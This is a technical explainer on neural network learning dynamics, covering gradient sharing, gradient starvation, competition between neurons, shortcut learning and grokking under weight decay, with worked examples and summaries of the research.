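The paper gives the number of possible inputs as $12^4$, or 20,736, but this appears to be an error for $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, since each of the 12 tokens can take four values. The training set therefore covers about one input in 8,000, not one in ten. However, only the first five tokens matter, and they have 1,024 combinations. If the examples were drawn at random, about 86% of these combinations would appear in the training set, so the main difficulty is learning to ignore the other seven tokens.

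The easier task gives much better evidence for ignoring the endings. With $p = 2$, the first five tokens have only 32 combinations, so a training set of the same size would show each one about 64 times with varying endings, compared with about twice for $p = 4$. Accidental links between the endings and the answers average out far better over 64 examples than over two. This may be part of why the curriculum worked, along with the counting sub-circuit that the researchers emphasise.

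The curriculum result and the attention maps support different parts of the claim. Both stages of the curriculum used the full dataset for every update, so there were no differences between batches to average out. The curriculum changed the starting point for the $p = 4$ stage, and the result fits the earlier finding that gradient descent builds on what the current weights already do. The result does not isolate the effect of the counting sub-circuit, because the first stage changed all the weights. Transferring only the attention weights, or only the later neurons, would help show which part mattered.

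To explain why the memorising network did not find the general solution, the researchers mixed its weights with the curriculum network's in varying proportions. The loss rose steeply between the two networks, and the researchers concluded that this barrier kept the memorising network in a bad local minimum (a point from which every small change raises the loss).

Even when the loss rises along the straight line between two solutions, a curved path may connect them without any rise. Take two pathways whose strengths $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ must add up to 1. In one solution, $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and the other weights are 0. In the second, $a_2 = b_2 = 1$ and the other weights are 0. Halfway along the straight line, all four weights are 0.5, the output is 0.5, and the loss has risen from 0 to 0.125. But if $a_1 = b_1 = \cos\theta$ and $a_2 = b_2 = \sin\theta$, the output is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta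 = 1$ all the way from one solution to the other, so the loss stays at 0.

Even if the path were flat, the loss would give the memorising network almost no push towards the general solution because, as in Shah's objection to Pope, the network already fits its training examples.

### Gradients shared between examples

The drift in the earlier argument has to come from something that many examples have in common. If $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, a small step on that example changes the loss on example $j$ by approximately

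$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\; g_i \cdot g_j$$

where $g_i \cdot g_j$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning from one example helps on the other. If it is zero, the other example is unaffected to this approximation, and if it is negative, the other gets worse.

Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in a 2026 workshop paper, *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, that language models generalise because examples share gradients. An update that many examples have in common produces a solution that works for all of them and so should also work on new ones. They report that this hypothesis can explain how circuits emerge. The idea resembles Pope's combined attention head, which every example strengthens, but is stated in terms of measurable gradients.

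Even a small part shared by every example's gradient can dominate the sum over many examples. Suppose each gradient has length 1, with a common part of length 0.1 and the rest pointing in unrelated directions. The average cosine similarity between two gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is then only 0.01. But over 10,000 examples, the common parts add up to 1,000 and the rest to about 100, as in the drift-and-noise table.

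Measurements suggest that this similarity between gradients matters for learning, but they don't show whether it causes learning or results from it. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares language models retrained to predict time series with models that start from random weights. Across 32 held-out series, the gradients of the randomly started models had almost no similarity until between steps 64 and 256, when the loss began to fall. In the pretrained models, similarity was high and the loss fell from the first step. The paper concludes that effective training requires coherent gradients. But a forming circuit could also produce the similarity, because a pathway with tiny weights gets only tiny gradients until it has grown. A similarity as small as 0.01 would also be hard to distinguish from zero in these measurements.

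An experiment that changes the similarity between gradients is more informative. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an optimiser that makes gradients from different data sources more similar, and tested it on language models with 130 million to 3 billion weights. They report better results on downstream tasks at the same pretraining loss. This suggests that shared gradients affect which solution training finds, even when they don't lower the training loss.

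A weight update that lowers the loss on some examples can also raise it on others. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that language models' loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training. They attribute this slowdown to *zero-sum learning*, in which the gradients of different examples become systematically opposed. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it.

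A pathway that consistently helps on some examples and hurts on others can keep a nonzero strength, whereas the effects of chance correlations average out over training. Suppose a pathway is active on every example, but the correct output is 1 on 70% of them and 0 on the rest. Under squared error, gradient descent brings the pathway's strength to 0.7 and keeps it there, even though the pathway increases the error on the other 30%. Its strength can fall further only if another pathway learns to distinguish the two kinds of example.

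## How pathways that do the same job compete

Two pathways that start equally strong and receive identical copies of the input end up contributing equally to the output. If one grows faster, it comes to contribute more, because both learn from the same remaining error and any error the faster pathway removes can no longer train the slower one.

### Two pathways and one error

Suppose each pathway has two equal weights, and the pathways read inputs of size $c_1$ and $c_2$. The output is $c_1s_1 + c_2s_2$ and the correct output is 1. A larger input makes the output respond more to the weights behind it, so the growth law becomes

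$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2\,c_i\,s_i\,(1 - c_1s_1 - c_2s_2)$$

The bracket is the remaining error, and it is the same for both pathways. Nothing else connects them. Both start at a strength of 0.01. Equal inputs give the equal split again, but with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.5$ the result is very different:

| Time $t$ | Pathway 1's contribution | Pathway 2's contribution | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
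| 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.029 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.048 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |

Trained alone, pathway 2 would have learned to produce the whole output, getting halfway at $t \approx 5.3$. When both pathways train together, pathway 1 has removed nearly all the error by then, leaving little to train pathway 2. This slowing of one pathway's learning by another is called *gradient starvation*.

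Pathway 2's contribution grows about tenfold and then stalls, but its share of the output drops from a third to a twentieth because the rest of the output grows more. A pathway starved of gradient can therefore become unimportant even if its contribution never shrinks.

Dividing one growth equation by the other removes the error and leaves a simple relation between the two strengths:

$$\frac{s_2}{s_2(0)} = \left(\frac{s_1}{s_1(0)}\right)^{c_2/c_1}$$

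In the example, pathway 1 grows 95-fold and pathway 2 grows by the square root of that. How lopsided the result is depends on the difference in inputs and on how far the pathways have to grow:

| $c_2$ (with $c_1 = 1$) | Starting strength of both | Final shares of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 51% and 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 63% and 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 81% and 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 95% and 5% |

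Pathways with only one weight each also compete, but less sharply. If both weights started from zero, the shares for $c_2 = 0.5$ would be 80% and 20%.

### Head starts in longer pathways

A pathway can also end up stronger because it starts stronger. With two weights per pathway and equal inputs, the ratio of the pathways' strengths stays constant. A pathway that starts 10% weaker than the other also ends 10% weaker, so the two contribute 53% and 47% of the combined strength.

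The gap widens in longer pathways because a weak pathway grows disproportionately slowly. If two pathways of four weights each start with strengths of 0.0001 and 0.00009, they finish with about 98% and 2% of the output. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied this kind of competition in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, and later work describes their result as "winner-takes-all".

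*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) gives direct evidence that one pathway's success depends on the other. It describes a network with two pathways, each four layers deep. The researchers restricted the signal through one pathway for only the first 150 passes through the data, the period that determines which pathway wins, and the other pathway learned all the features. They saw similar effects in networks with non-linear functions.

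### Pinson's race between neurons

In these examples, someone laid out the pathways in advance. In an ordinary network, many neurons start in random directions and gradually come to do the same job. Hannah Pinson's *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (2026) analyses how this happens in networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Her workshop slides list the paper as work in progress.

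The neurons in her networks are *ReLUs*, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. A neuron that outputs zero on an example gets no gradient from it, so each neuron learns only from the examples that activate it. A neuron's incoming weights form a vector whose direction determines which inputs the neuron responds to and whose length, or *norm*, determines how strongly it responds. Its outgoing weights form another vector, with one entry for each class.

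Pinson divides the process into three parts, which overlap in time:

1. *Alignment.* The outgoing weights turn until the neuron raises the score of one class and lowers the other's. Which class it favours depends on where it receives more signal. The incoming weights turn towards a target direction, which early in training is roughly the summed inputs of the favoured class minus those of the other, counting only examples that activate the neuron. Neurons that start in similar directions respond to similar examples, so they have similar targets and converge.
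2. *Unlocking.* A neuron at right angles to its target changes direction quickly but hardly grows. As the angle closes, its norms start to grow.
3. *Racing.* The neurons that get close to the target first grow first and remove most of the error. This slows the growth of every neuron in the group, including those still turning.

Earlier work had described alignment as nearly complete before the norms begin to grow. Pinson's main addition is that the two processes overlap, which gives neurons with a favourable starting direction a lead in size as well. If $a$ is the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms, and $\delta$ is the angle between its incoming weights and the target, then

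$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\lVert\gamma\rVert\,\cos(\delta)\;a$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The vector $\gamma$ averages the inputs that activate the neuron, weighted by their remaining error and with opposite signs for the two classes. It points in the target direction, and its length $\lVert\gamma\rVert$ shrinks as the error falls. (Pinson's gradient equations give twice this rate when the two norms are equal, but the factor only changes the time scale.)

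This is the growth law of the two-pathway example in another form. The product $a$ takes the place of the strength, $\cos(\delta)$ takes the place of the input size $c$, and $\lVert\gamma\rVert$ carries the shared error. As long as the error and the angles stay roughly constant, every neuron grows exponentially, and the ratio between two neurons $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grows as

$$\frac{a_\alpha}{a_\beta} \propto e^{\,\eta\lVert\gamma\rVert(\cos\delta_\alpha - \cos\delta_\beta)\,t}$$

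Pinson concludes that even a marginal advantage in alignment "is amplified exponentially". The formula supports this, but the exponential phase ends once the leading neurons have removed much of the error. If neuron $\alpha$ has grown 100-fold by then from an angle of 18°, a rival at 26° has grown about 78-fold, so the lead is less than 30%. A rival at 60° has grown only about 11-fold. Similarly, in the two-pathway example, a 10% advantage in input produced shares of 63% and 37%. A small advantage is decisive only if the neurons start very small and have a long way to grow. The angles also change during training, and a rival that turns quickly towards the target reduces its disadvantage.

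Pinson tested the account on photographs from CIFAR-10, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. Each network had 250 hidden neurons. She measured how similar the neurons' weight directions had become and merged neurons whose weights pointed the same way.

| Training images | Starting weights | What happened during training | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Very small | Long plateau, strong alignment, clear exponential growth | 150 neurons left, loss 0.1% higher |
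| 200 | Conventional size | No plateau, weaker alignment, less clear exponential growth | Harms the loss |
| 2,000 | Conventional size | More alignment than with 200 images, but even less clear exponential growth | Harms the loss |

In all three settings, the neurons' angles early in training predicted their final norms. In the small-weight network, even the angles before training predicted them well. This is better evidence of competition than the fact that neurons in the small-weight network could be merged successfully. The merging shows that many neurons had become duplicates, but not that some had kept others from growing, because two duplicates can both be strong.

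That evidence is still correlational. A neuron with a favourable angle would grow faster even if the others had no effect on it. Removing the leading neurons early and checking whether the rest grow larger would distinguish competition from independent growth, much as the handicap did in the two-pathway experiment. The results are also weaker with conventional starting weights, which are closer to ordinary practice.

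*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds similar feedback in networks that learn modular addition. These networks represent numbers with waves of different frequencies. A frequency whose weights are better aligned grows faster, and its growth speeds up the alignment. For the case it analyses, the paper proves that the starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

Pinson presents her account as an explanation of lottery tickets, small subnetworks that train well alone from their initial weights. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, argue that the lottery analogy is misleading because it treats subnetworks as separable from the rest of the network. The race equations don't assume this separability, since each neuron's growth depends on the error that all the others leave.

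### Why shared pathways often win

A neuron's direction is not the only thing that can make it grow faster. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, extended the theory of deep linear networks to networks with gates, which switch pathways on or off depending on the input. Each pathway is linear while it is on, but the network as a whole can compute non-linear functions. The error that trains pathway $p$ is

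$$\mathcal{E}(p) = \Sigma^{yx}(p) - \sum_j W_j\,\Sigma^x(j,p)$$

The first term measures how the pathway's input varies with the correct output. The sum subtracts what all the pathways to the same output already supply. $W_j$ is the product of the weights along pathway $j$, and $\Sigma^x(j,p)$ measures how strongly the inputs of $j$ and $p$ vary together on examples where both are switched on. If two pathways are never on together, $\Sigma^x(j,p)$ is zero and neither can reduce the other's learning signal, even if both lead to the same output.

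The equations also show that weights grow faster when more pathways run through them. Saxe and colleagues used a task in which a network had to connect any of $M$ kinds of input to any of $M$ kinds of output. For $M = 10$, there are 100 routes from input to output. The routes can each have their own hidden weights or all share the same ones. At equal strengths and equal error, the shared hidden weights grow 100 times faster than the dedicated ones, because all 100 routes train them. The shared input and output weights grow ten times faster. If a network contains both arrangements, the shared one removes the error first.

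This quantifies Pope's idea that a combined attention head should replace two separate ones, and explains how such a race can lead to generalisation. Once the shared hidden weights can handle every kind of input and output, the network can connect pairs it has never seen together. In the simulations, sharing reliably won when training covered about 40% of the routes. With less coverage, fewer routes trained the shared weights, so their speed advantage was too small.

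Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, where they created thousands of routes by rotating the inputs and rearranging the outputs. Networks learned the trained routes at every scale of starting weights tested, but only networks with small starting weights generalised to the untrained routes. With large weights, each kind of input kept its own random representation, as expected in the lazy regime.

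The researchers chose the gates in these experiments, so the network did not have to learn which pathway to use for which input. In a ReLU network, the gates depend on the weights and change as the network learns. The gated theory still matched the learning curve of a ReLU network on the small XOR task, where the answer is positive only if two inputs differ. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) developed the approach further for ReLU networks in *Make Haste Slowly*. Pinson treats the gates as fixed only for groups of neurons that have begun to align, and only until their loss starts to fall.

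### When the fastest pathway is a shortcut

Competition favours pathways that grow quickly, whether or not they reflect the rule that generates the answers. A spurious pathway, which researchers usually call a *shortcut*, can grow faster because its signal is larger, it helps on more of the training examples, or it needs fewer weights in a row.

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They considered examples that all contain one useful feature, while only some also contain another. Learning the common feature reduces the error on every example, including those that would have taught the network the rarer feature, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

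In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea. One feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the trained network's response to the second. The definition compares networks at the end of different training runs, so the starved feature doesn't have to weaken during any of them. The two-pathway example fits this definition because raising $c_1$ from 0.5 to 1, with $c_2$ fixed at 0.5, cuts pathway 2's final contribution from 0.5 to 0.05.

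The proof covers two features in a network in the lazy regime, trained to separate two classes with *cross-entropy*, the same kind of loss that language models use. Under this loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer, which starts at about 0.5. If a shortcut raises the probability of the right answer to 99.3%, the example's gradient on every other pathway becomes about 75 times smaller. It never reaches zero, so the slower pathway keeps growing, but very slowly.

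A small change in the data can trigger this. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay and switching to Adam did not restore the curve.

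They also trained networks to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, after colouring each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test examples.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, coloured digits | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| With a penalty on large outputs, coloured digits | 70.0% | 68.4% |
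| Ordinary, grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied on colour, partly because of learning speed and partly because colour predicted the *training* labels better. The researchers had made 25% of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. A method that compared the finished pathways by training loss would therefore also have chosen colour.

The penalty in the second row, which Pezeshki and colleagues call *spectral decoupling*, keeps the network from becoming too confident, so examples continue to produce a gradient after the shortcut fits them. The researchers then tested the networks on images with colour but no digit. The ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, which means both had learned to use colour, but the penalised network had also learned shape. This supports the starvation account, because the continuing gradient let the slower pathway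 grow without removing the faster one. However, the researchers used the test data to tune the penalty, and they present the result as a probe of the mechanism.

The shortcut was probably not the best available rule in a task that involved telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network got 94.6% right on average but only 40.4% in its worst group, the blond men. Hair colour is visible in their photographs too, so a network that had learned it properly should have done much better. A version of the penalty with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

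Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either gives zero training loss. Once it follows the arrows, it has no error left from which to learn chess. Starvation can also help if the dominant features carry over to new data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker accidental patterns.

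### How late starters catch up

A slower pathway can recover if the shortcut leaves some examples unsolved. Suppose a shortcut has already removed the error on 90% of the examples and is inactive on the rest, while the pathway for the general rule has two weights and a strength of only 0.0001. Only the remaining 10% of the examples train the general pathway, so it begins to grow at a tenth of its normal rate. It would reach half its full strength at $t \approx 4.6$ without the shortcut, but with the shortcut it takes until about $t = 50$. If the shortcut works on 99% of the examples, it takes until about $t = 500$. If the shortcut works on all of them, the general pathway never catches up.

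As the general pathway grows, it and the shortcut together produce too large an output on examples where both are active. This error pushes both pathways down, but examples without the shortcut keep pushing the general one up. Competition therefore gradually shrinks the shortcut, which starvation alone did not do.

Some pathways that start growing late do a separate job, so they don't need to displace others. In one of Pinson's experiments, the data formed four clusters whose inputs differed in size. The neurons aligned in four groups at four speeds, and the loss fell in four steps. The fast groups could not eliminate the error on the slow groups' examples. Pinson warns that deleting neurons with small norms early in training could therefore remove groups that haven't started to grow. The order can also change within a group, because the target directions shift once the loss begins to fall,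 and a neuron that pointed the wrong way may then be well aligned.

Large training steps can also reverse the result of a race. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, looked at how steeply the loss curves around different solutions. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the learning rate times this curvature, called *sharpness*, is less than 2. At a larger value, each step overshoots by more than it corrects. For pathways of $L$ equal weights that together produce the correct output, the sharpness is

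$$\lambda = L \sum_h s_h^{\,2 - 2/L}$$

With two pathways of four weights, the sharpness is 4 if one pathway supplies the whole output and 2.83 if they share it equally. At a learning rate of 0.6, for example, gradient descent can settle on an equal split but not on the single-pathway solution. Kim and Lee found that one pathway took the lead at first, as it does with small steps. As the output neared the correct value, the error began to swing between positive and negative, which gradually moved part of the output to the other pathway. This effect disappears with two-weight pathways because the sharpness is the same however they divide the output.

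The same reversal occurred in a three-layer network with non-linear functions. Kim and Lee argue that practical training often uses steps large enough to overshoot in this way, so one pathway would win permanently less often than the small-step theory predicts. But their networks had only two parallel pathways, and it is unclear how often such reversals happen in large models.

A stalled pathway also keeps the strength it had reached, which gives it a head start if the data change. If pathway 1's input disappeared at the end of the two-pathway example, pathway 2 would reach half the correct output after 3.0 more units of time, compared with 5.3 from its original starting point. Anything that shrinks the stalled pathway's weights, such as weight decay, reduces this head start.

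## How weight decay replaces memorisation with a general rule

Some networks show *grokking*, a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has reached 100%. This is unexpected because pathways stop competing once no training error is left, so the network should hardly change any more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a clear case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 updates, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

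These networks first memorised the examples and later learned the rule. The best-tested explanation relies on *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

### Circuit efficiency

A network gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the correct answer's logit up, because more confidence in a correct answer always lowers the loss. Weight decay counteracts this, and with plain gradient descent it has the same effect as adding a loss penalty proportional to the *squared norm*, the sum of the squares of all the weights.

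*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Suppose a general circuit produces 2 units of logit per unit of squared norm, and a memorising circuit produces 1. A logit of 10 then requires 5 units of squared norm from the general circuit alone, 10 from the memorising circuit alone, or 7.5 in total if each supplies half. All three arrangements fit the training examples equally well, but the weight decay penalty is lowest when the general circuit produces the whole logit.

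Weight decay can eliminate the less efficient circuit or only weaken it, depending on how the output scales with the weights. The example assumes that the logit grows in proportion to the squared norm, which is true of pathways with two equal weights. If each circuit is a single weight, the penalty grows with the square of the logit, so splitting the logit between the circuits reduces the total. Suppose a logit of 10 still carries a penalty of 5 from the general circuit alone or 10 from the memorising circuit alone. The total penalty is then lowest, at 3.3, when the general circuit supplies 6.7 of the logit and the memorising circuit supplies 3.3. With three weights in a row, an even split has a penalty of 9.4, and moving output from the memorising circuit to the general one first raises the penalty slightly, from 10 to 10.4. Varma and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple model.

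### How the general circuit takes over

Adding weight decay of strength $\lambda$ to the growth law for two-weight pathways shows why the change comes late:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2g\,(4r - \lambda) \qquad\qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = 2m\,(2r - \lambda)$$

Here $g$ and $m$ are the logits that the general and memorising circuits contribute on the training examples. The remaining error $r$ is the probability that the network assigns to wrong answers. The numbers 4 and 2 are the input sizes that produce efficiencies of 2 and 1.

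Let $\lambda$ be 0.01, and suppose the general circuit started so weak that it contributes a logit of only 0.001 when the network has finished memorising. The memorising circuit stops growing when $2r = \lambda$, at an error of 0.5% and a logit of about 5.3. The general circuit still grows by 2% per unit of time at that error. As its output increases, the error falls below 0.5% and the memorising circuit begins to shrink.

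| Time after memorisation | General circuit's share of the logit (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 320 | 10% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 650 | 90% |
| 890 | 99% |

Suppose the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer on test inputs with the same confidence as on training inputs. Test accuracy then stays at zero until $t \approx 460$, when the general circuit, which has been growing all along, overtakes the memorising circuit. By the end, the logit has risen from 5.3 to 6.0 while the squared norm has fallen from 5.3 to 3.0.

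If weight decay is ten times weaker, the general circuit takes about ten times as long to replace the memorising circuit. Without weight decay, the memorising circuit keeps reducing the error, so the general circuit receives little gradient.

Varma and colleagues simulated a similar pair of circuits, using fixed lookup tables whose outputs the network could scale up or down. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss, so there was no delay. Grokking needed a general circuit that was both more efficient and slower to learn.

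### Why memorisation costs more as data grow

A memorising circuit needs more weight for each new example it stores, while a circuit that computes the rule already handles any new example that follows the rule. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a *critical dataset size* at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay should favour the general circuit on datasets larger than this and the memorising circuit on smaller ones.

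They first measured the weight norm that memorisation and the general rule each require, using addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these networks could only memorise. They trained others on large datasets and kept those that relied on the rule, meaning that the known addition algorithm produced over 95% of the logits' size. For a given logit, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the general ones needed about the same norm at every size. The results varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the general ones.

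The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, an effect they call *ungrokking*. Every example in the subset came from the original data and followed the rule, so the general circuit still gave the right answer every time. The final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay. This also fits the theory, because the strength of weight decay affects how fast one circuit replaces the other, but not which circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

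Near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the output, leaving the network with middling test accuracy. The researchers looked for this *semi-grokking* in 200 training runs, each with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and found at least six clear cases. In many other runs, test accuracy stayed middling for millions of updates before rising to 100%. They suspect that these networks developed several general circuits in turn, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn.

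A single critical dataset size does not explain all of these results. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues concede that the idea of a critical size oversimplifies, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

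### Tracking the addition circuit

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained transformer adds, which let them follow the general circuit throughout training. The transformer treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers means combining two rotations. For inputs $a$ and $b$, each possible answer $c$ gets a logit close to a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right)$$

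The whole number $k$ is a frequency, and the analysed network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7, where all five cosines equal 1. A single frequency would not separate the answers well, because with $k = 14$ alone, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 while 7 scores 1. Adding all five cosines with equal weight gives 7 a score of 5 and 15 a score of only 1.4.

The researchers then defined two losses from these key frequencies:

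- *Restricted loss* keeps only the key frequencies in the logits and removes the rest. It falls as the general circuit improves.
- *Excluded loss* removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest. The researchers measured it on the training pairs, where it rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit.

| Phase | Updates | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
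| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

Training loss barely changed during circuit formation, although the network was gradually shifting from memorised answers to the rule. Test accuracy improved only during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which drowned out the general circuit on new pairs. Some of this noise remained in the finished network. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in its logits, the loss fell by 70%.

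The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both phases. Networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok, and those trained without weight decay or any other method that discourages overfitting did not grok. With enough training data, test loss fell together with training loss instead of after it.

Restricted and excluded loss depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the network after training. The two measures show gradual progress in hindsight, but the researchers could not use them to predict when test accuracy would jump.

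### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Weight norms show a similar shift from memorisation to a general rule on another task. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on sparse parity. Each input was a string of 40 values, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the values at three fixed positions. The network had to learn those positions from 1,000 examples.

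At each stage, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and looked for the smallest set that still gave the full network's predictions. This set was large before grokking, but afterwards it contained only six or eight neurons in each of five runs. The average norm of these neurons was similar to that of the others until shortly before test accuracy rose. Their average norm then grew rapidly, while that of the others slowly shrank. Some neurons that were important during memorisation grew slightly at first and then shrank almost to nothing.

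Merrill and colleagues chose the final group of neurons by the size of their weights, so those neurons were bound to have grown by the end. It is more informative that the network needed so few neurons and that their growth coincided with the rise in test accuracy. These findings also support the efficiency account, in which total norm can fall while the general circuit's norm rises.

The loss in this experiment becomes zero for an example once the network gets it right by a fixed margin. Weight decay then shrinks the weights with no opposing gradient from that example until the margin falls below the fixed value. The training examples therefore keep producing just enough gradient to maintain the circuits that fit them.

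Merrill and colleagues also found that the earlier, dense network was "not exactly memorizing". In a separate experiment with transformers, test accuracy on addition was above chance before grokking. That accuracy matched the share of test pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training pair. On division, where the order matters, test accuracy at that stage was near zero. The addition network had therefore learned part of the rule, that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, before it learned the rest.

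### Do shallow circuits merge into general ones?

This intermediate stage fits Pope's explanation of grokking better than it fits a sudden switch between two circuits. He expected narrow circuits to keep merging into more general ones, each reinforced by more examples, until one circuit covers the whole task.

Rohin Shah had proposed another explanation. A memorising solution is complicated, so gradient descent might raise its probability for the right answer to only, say, 95%. The network would then drift more or less at random until it found the simpler general solution, which would quickly reach 99%. In his reply to Pope, Shah agreed that most networks probably learn by gradual merging. He thought grokking was unusual because, in a simple mathematical task, there may be no useful intermediate solution between memorising and the true rule.

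Shah suggested a test. If the general circuit already exists when test accuracy starts to rise, a much higher learning rate should speed up the rest of the process. Pope tried this by raising the rate after 1,000 steps. The network learned the rule sooner with a rate 50 times higher, but never fully learned it with a rate 10 times higher. In both runs, training accuracy first fell to the level of test accuracy. Shah took these results as evidence against his own account, though they did not clearly support Pope's either.

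Later experiments count against parts of both explanations. Excluded loss rose steadily in Nanda and colleagues' network, which is hard to reconcile with random drift. Shah then co-wrote the study with Varma, which uses weight decay instead of drift to explain the shift to the general rule. That study still assumes that few circuits lie between memorising and the general rule, so the partial learning of addition is a problem for it too.

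Ungrokking is a problem for Pope's account. After researchers remove most of the training pairs, the general circuit is still right on all those that remain, so it should receive at least as much reinforcement as any circuit that memorises some of them, but memorising circuits still replace it. The number of examples a circuit gets right may help explain how a general circuit forms, but it cannot be the only factor in which circuit survives.

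### Does training replace old circuits or refine them?

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an online post from a 2023 research programme, argues that gradient descent usually refines a strategy it has already found, even if a completely different one would be simpler. It predicts that trained networks combine many easily learned circuits, and that in small models most of these circuits survive to the end of training.

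The post describes a network trained on images that each contained a handwritten digit and a pattern with the same label. Either one was enough to classify the image. The network learned a circuit for each at similar rates, and its loss was about ten times lower with both circuits than with only one.

Circuits that fail on different images can produce such a gain even if each solves most of the task. Suppose each of two circuits assigns all probability to the correct label on 90% of the images and spreads it evenly over ten labels on the rest. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 1% of the images. The average loss falls from 0.23 for one circuit to 0.023 for the two together.

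Both kinds of change occur in modular addition. The post reports that the network learns frequencies one after another, often in pairs or triples, and usually keeps them. It therefore refines its general solution by adding frequencies, while cleanup removes the memorised solution. The two accounts differ over whether the earlier circuit should survive after a better one forms. It should survive if it still corrects errors that the new circuit leaves, but weight decay will weaken it if it only adds to the weight norm.

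### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues consider their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because other researchers had observed grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has other tendencies that favour general circuits.

One possible cause of grokking is a slow move from lazy training to feature learning. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) studied networks that learn polynomials. With large starting weights, a network can fit its training data in the lazy regime, but it generalises only when it later leaves that regime. Weight decay can help it leave sooner, but the paper argues weight decay isn't always necessary. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) also reports grokking without weight decay, in a network with starting weights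 eight times their usual size.

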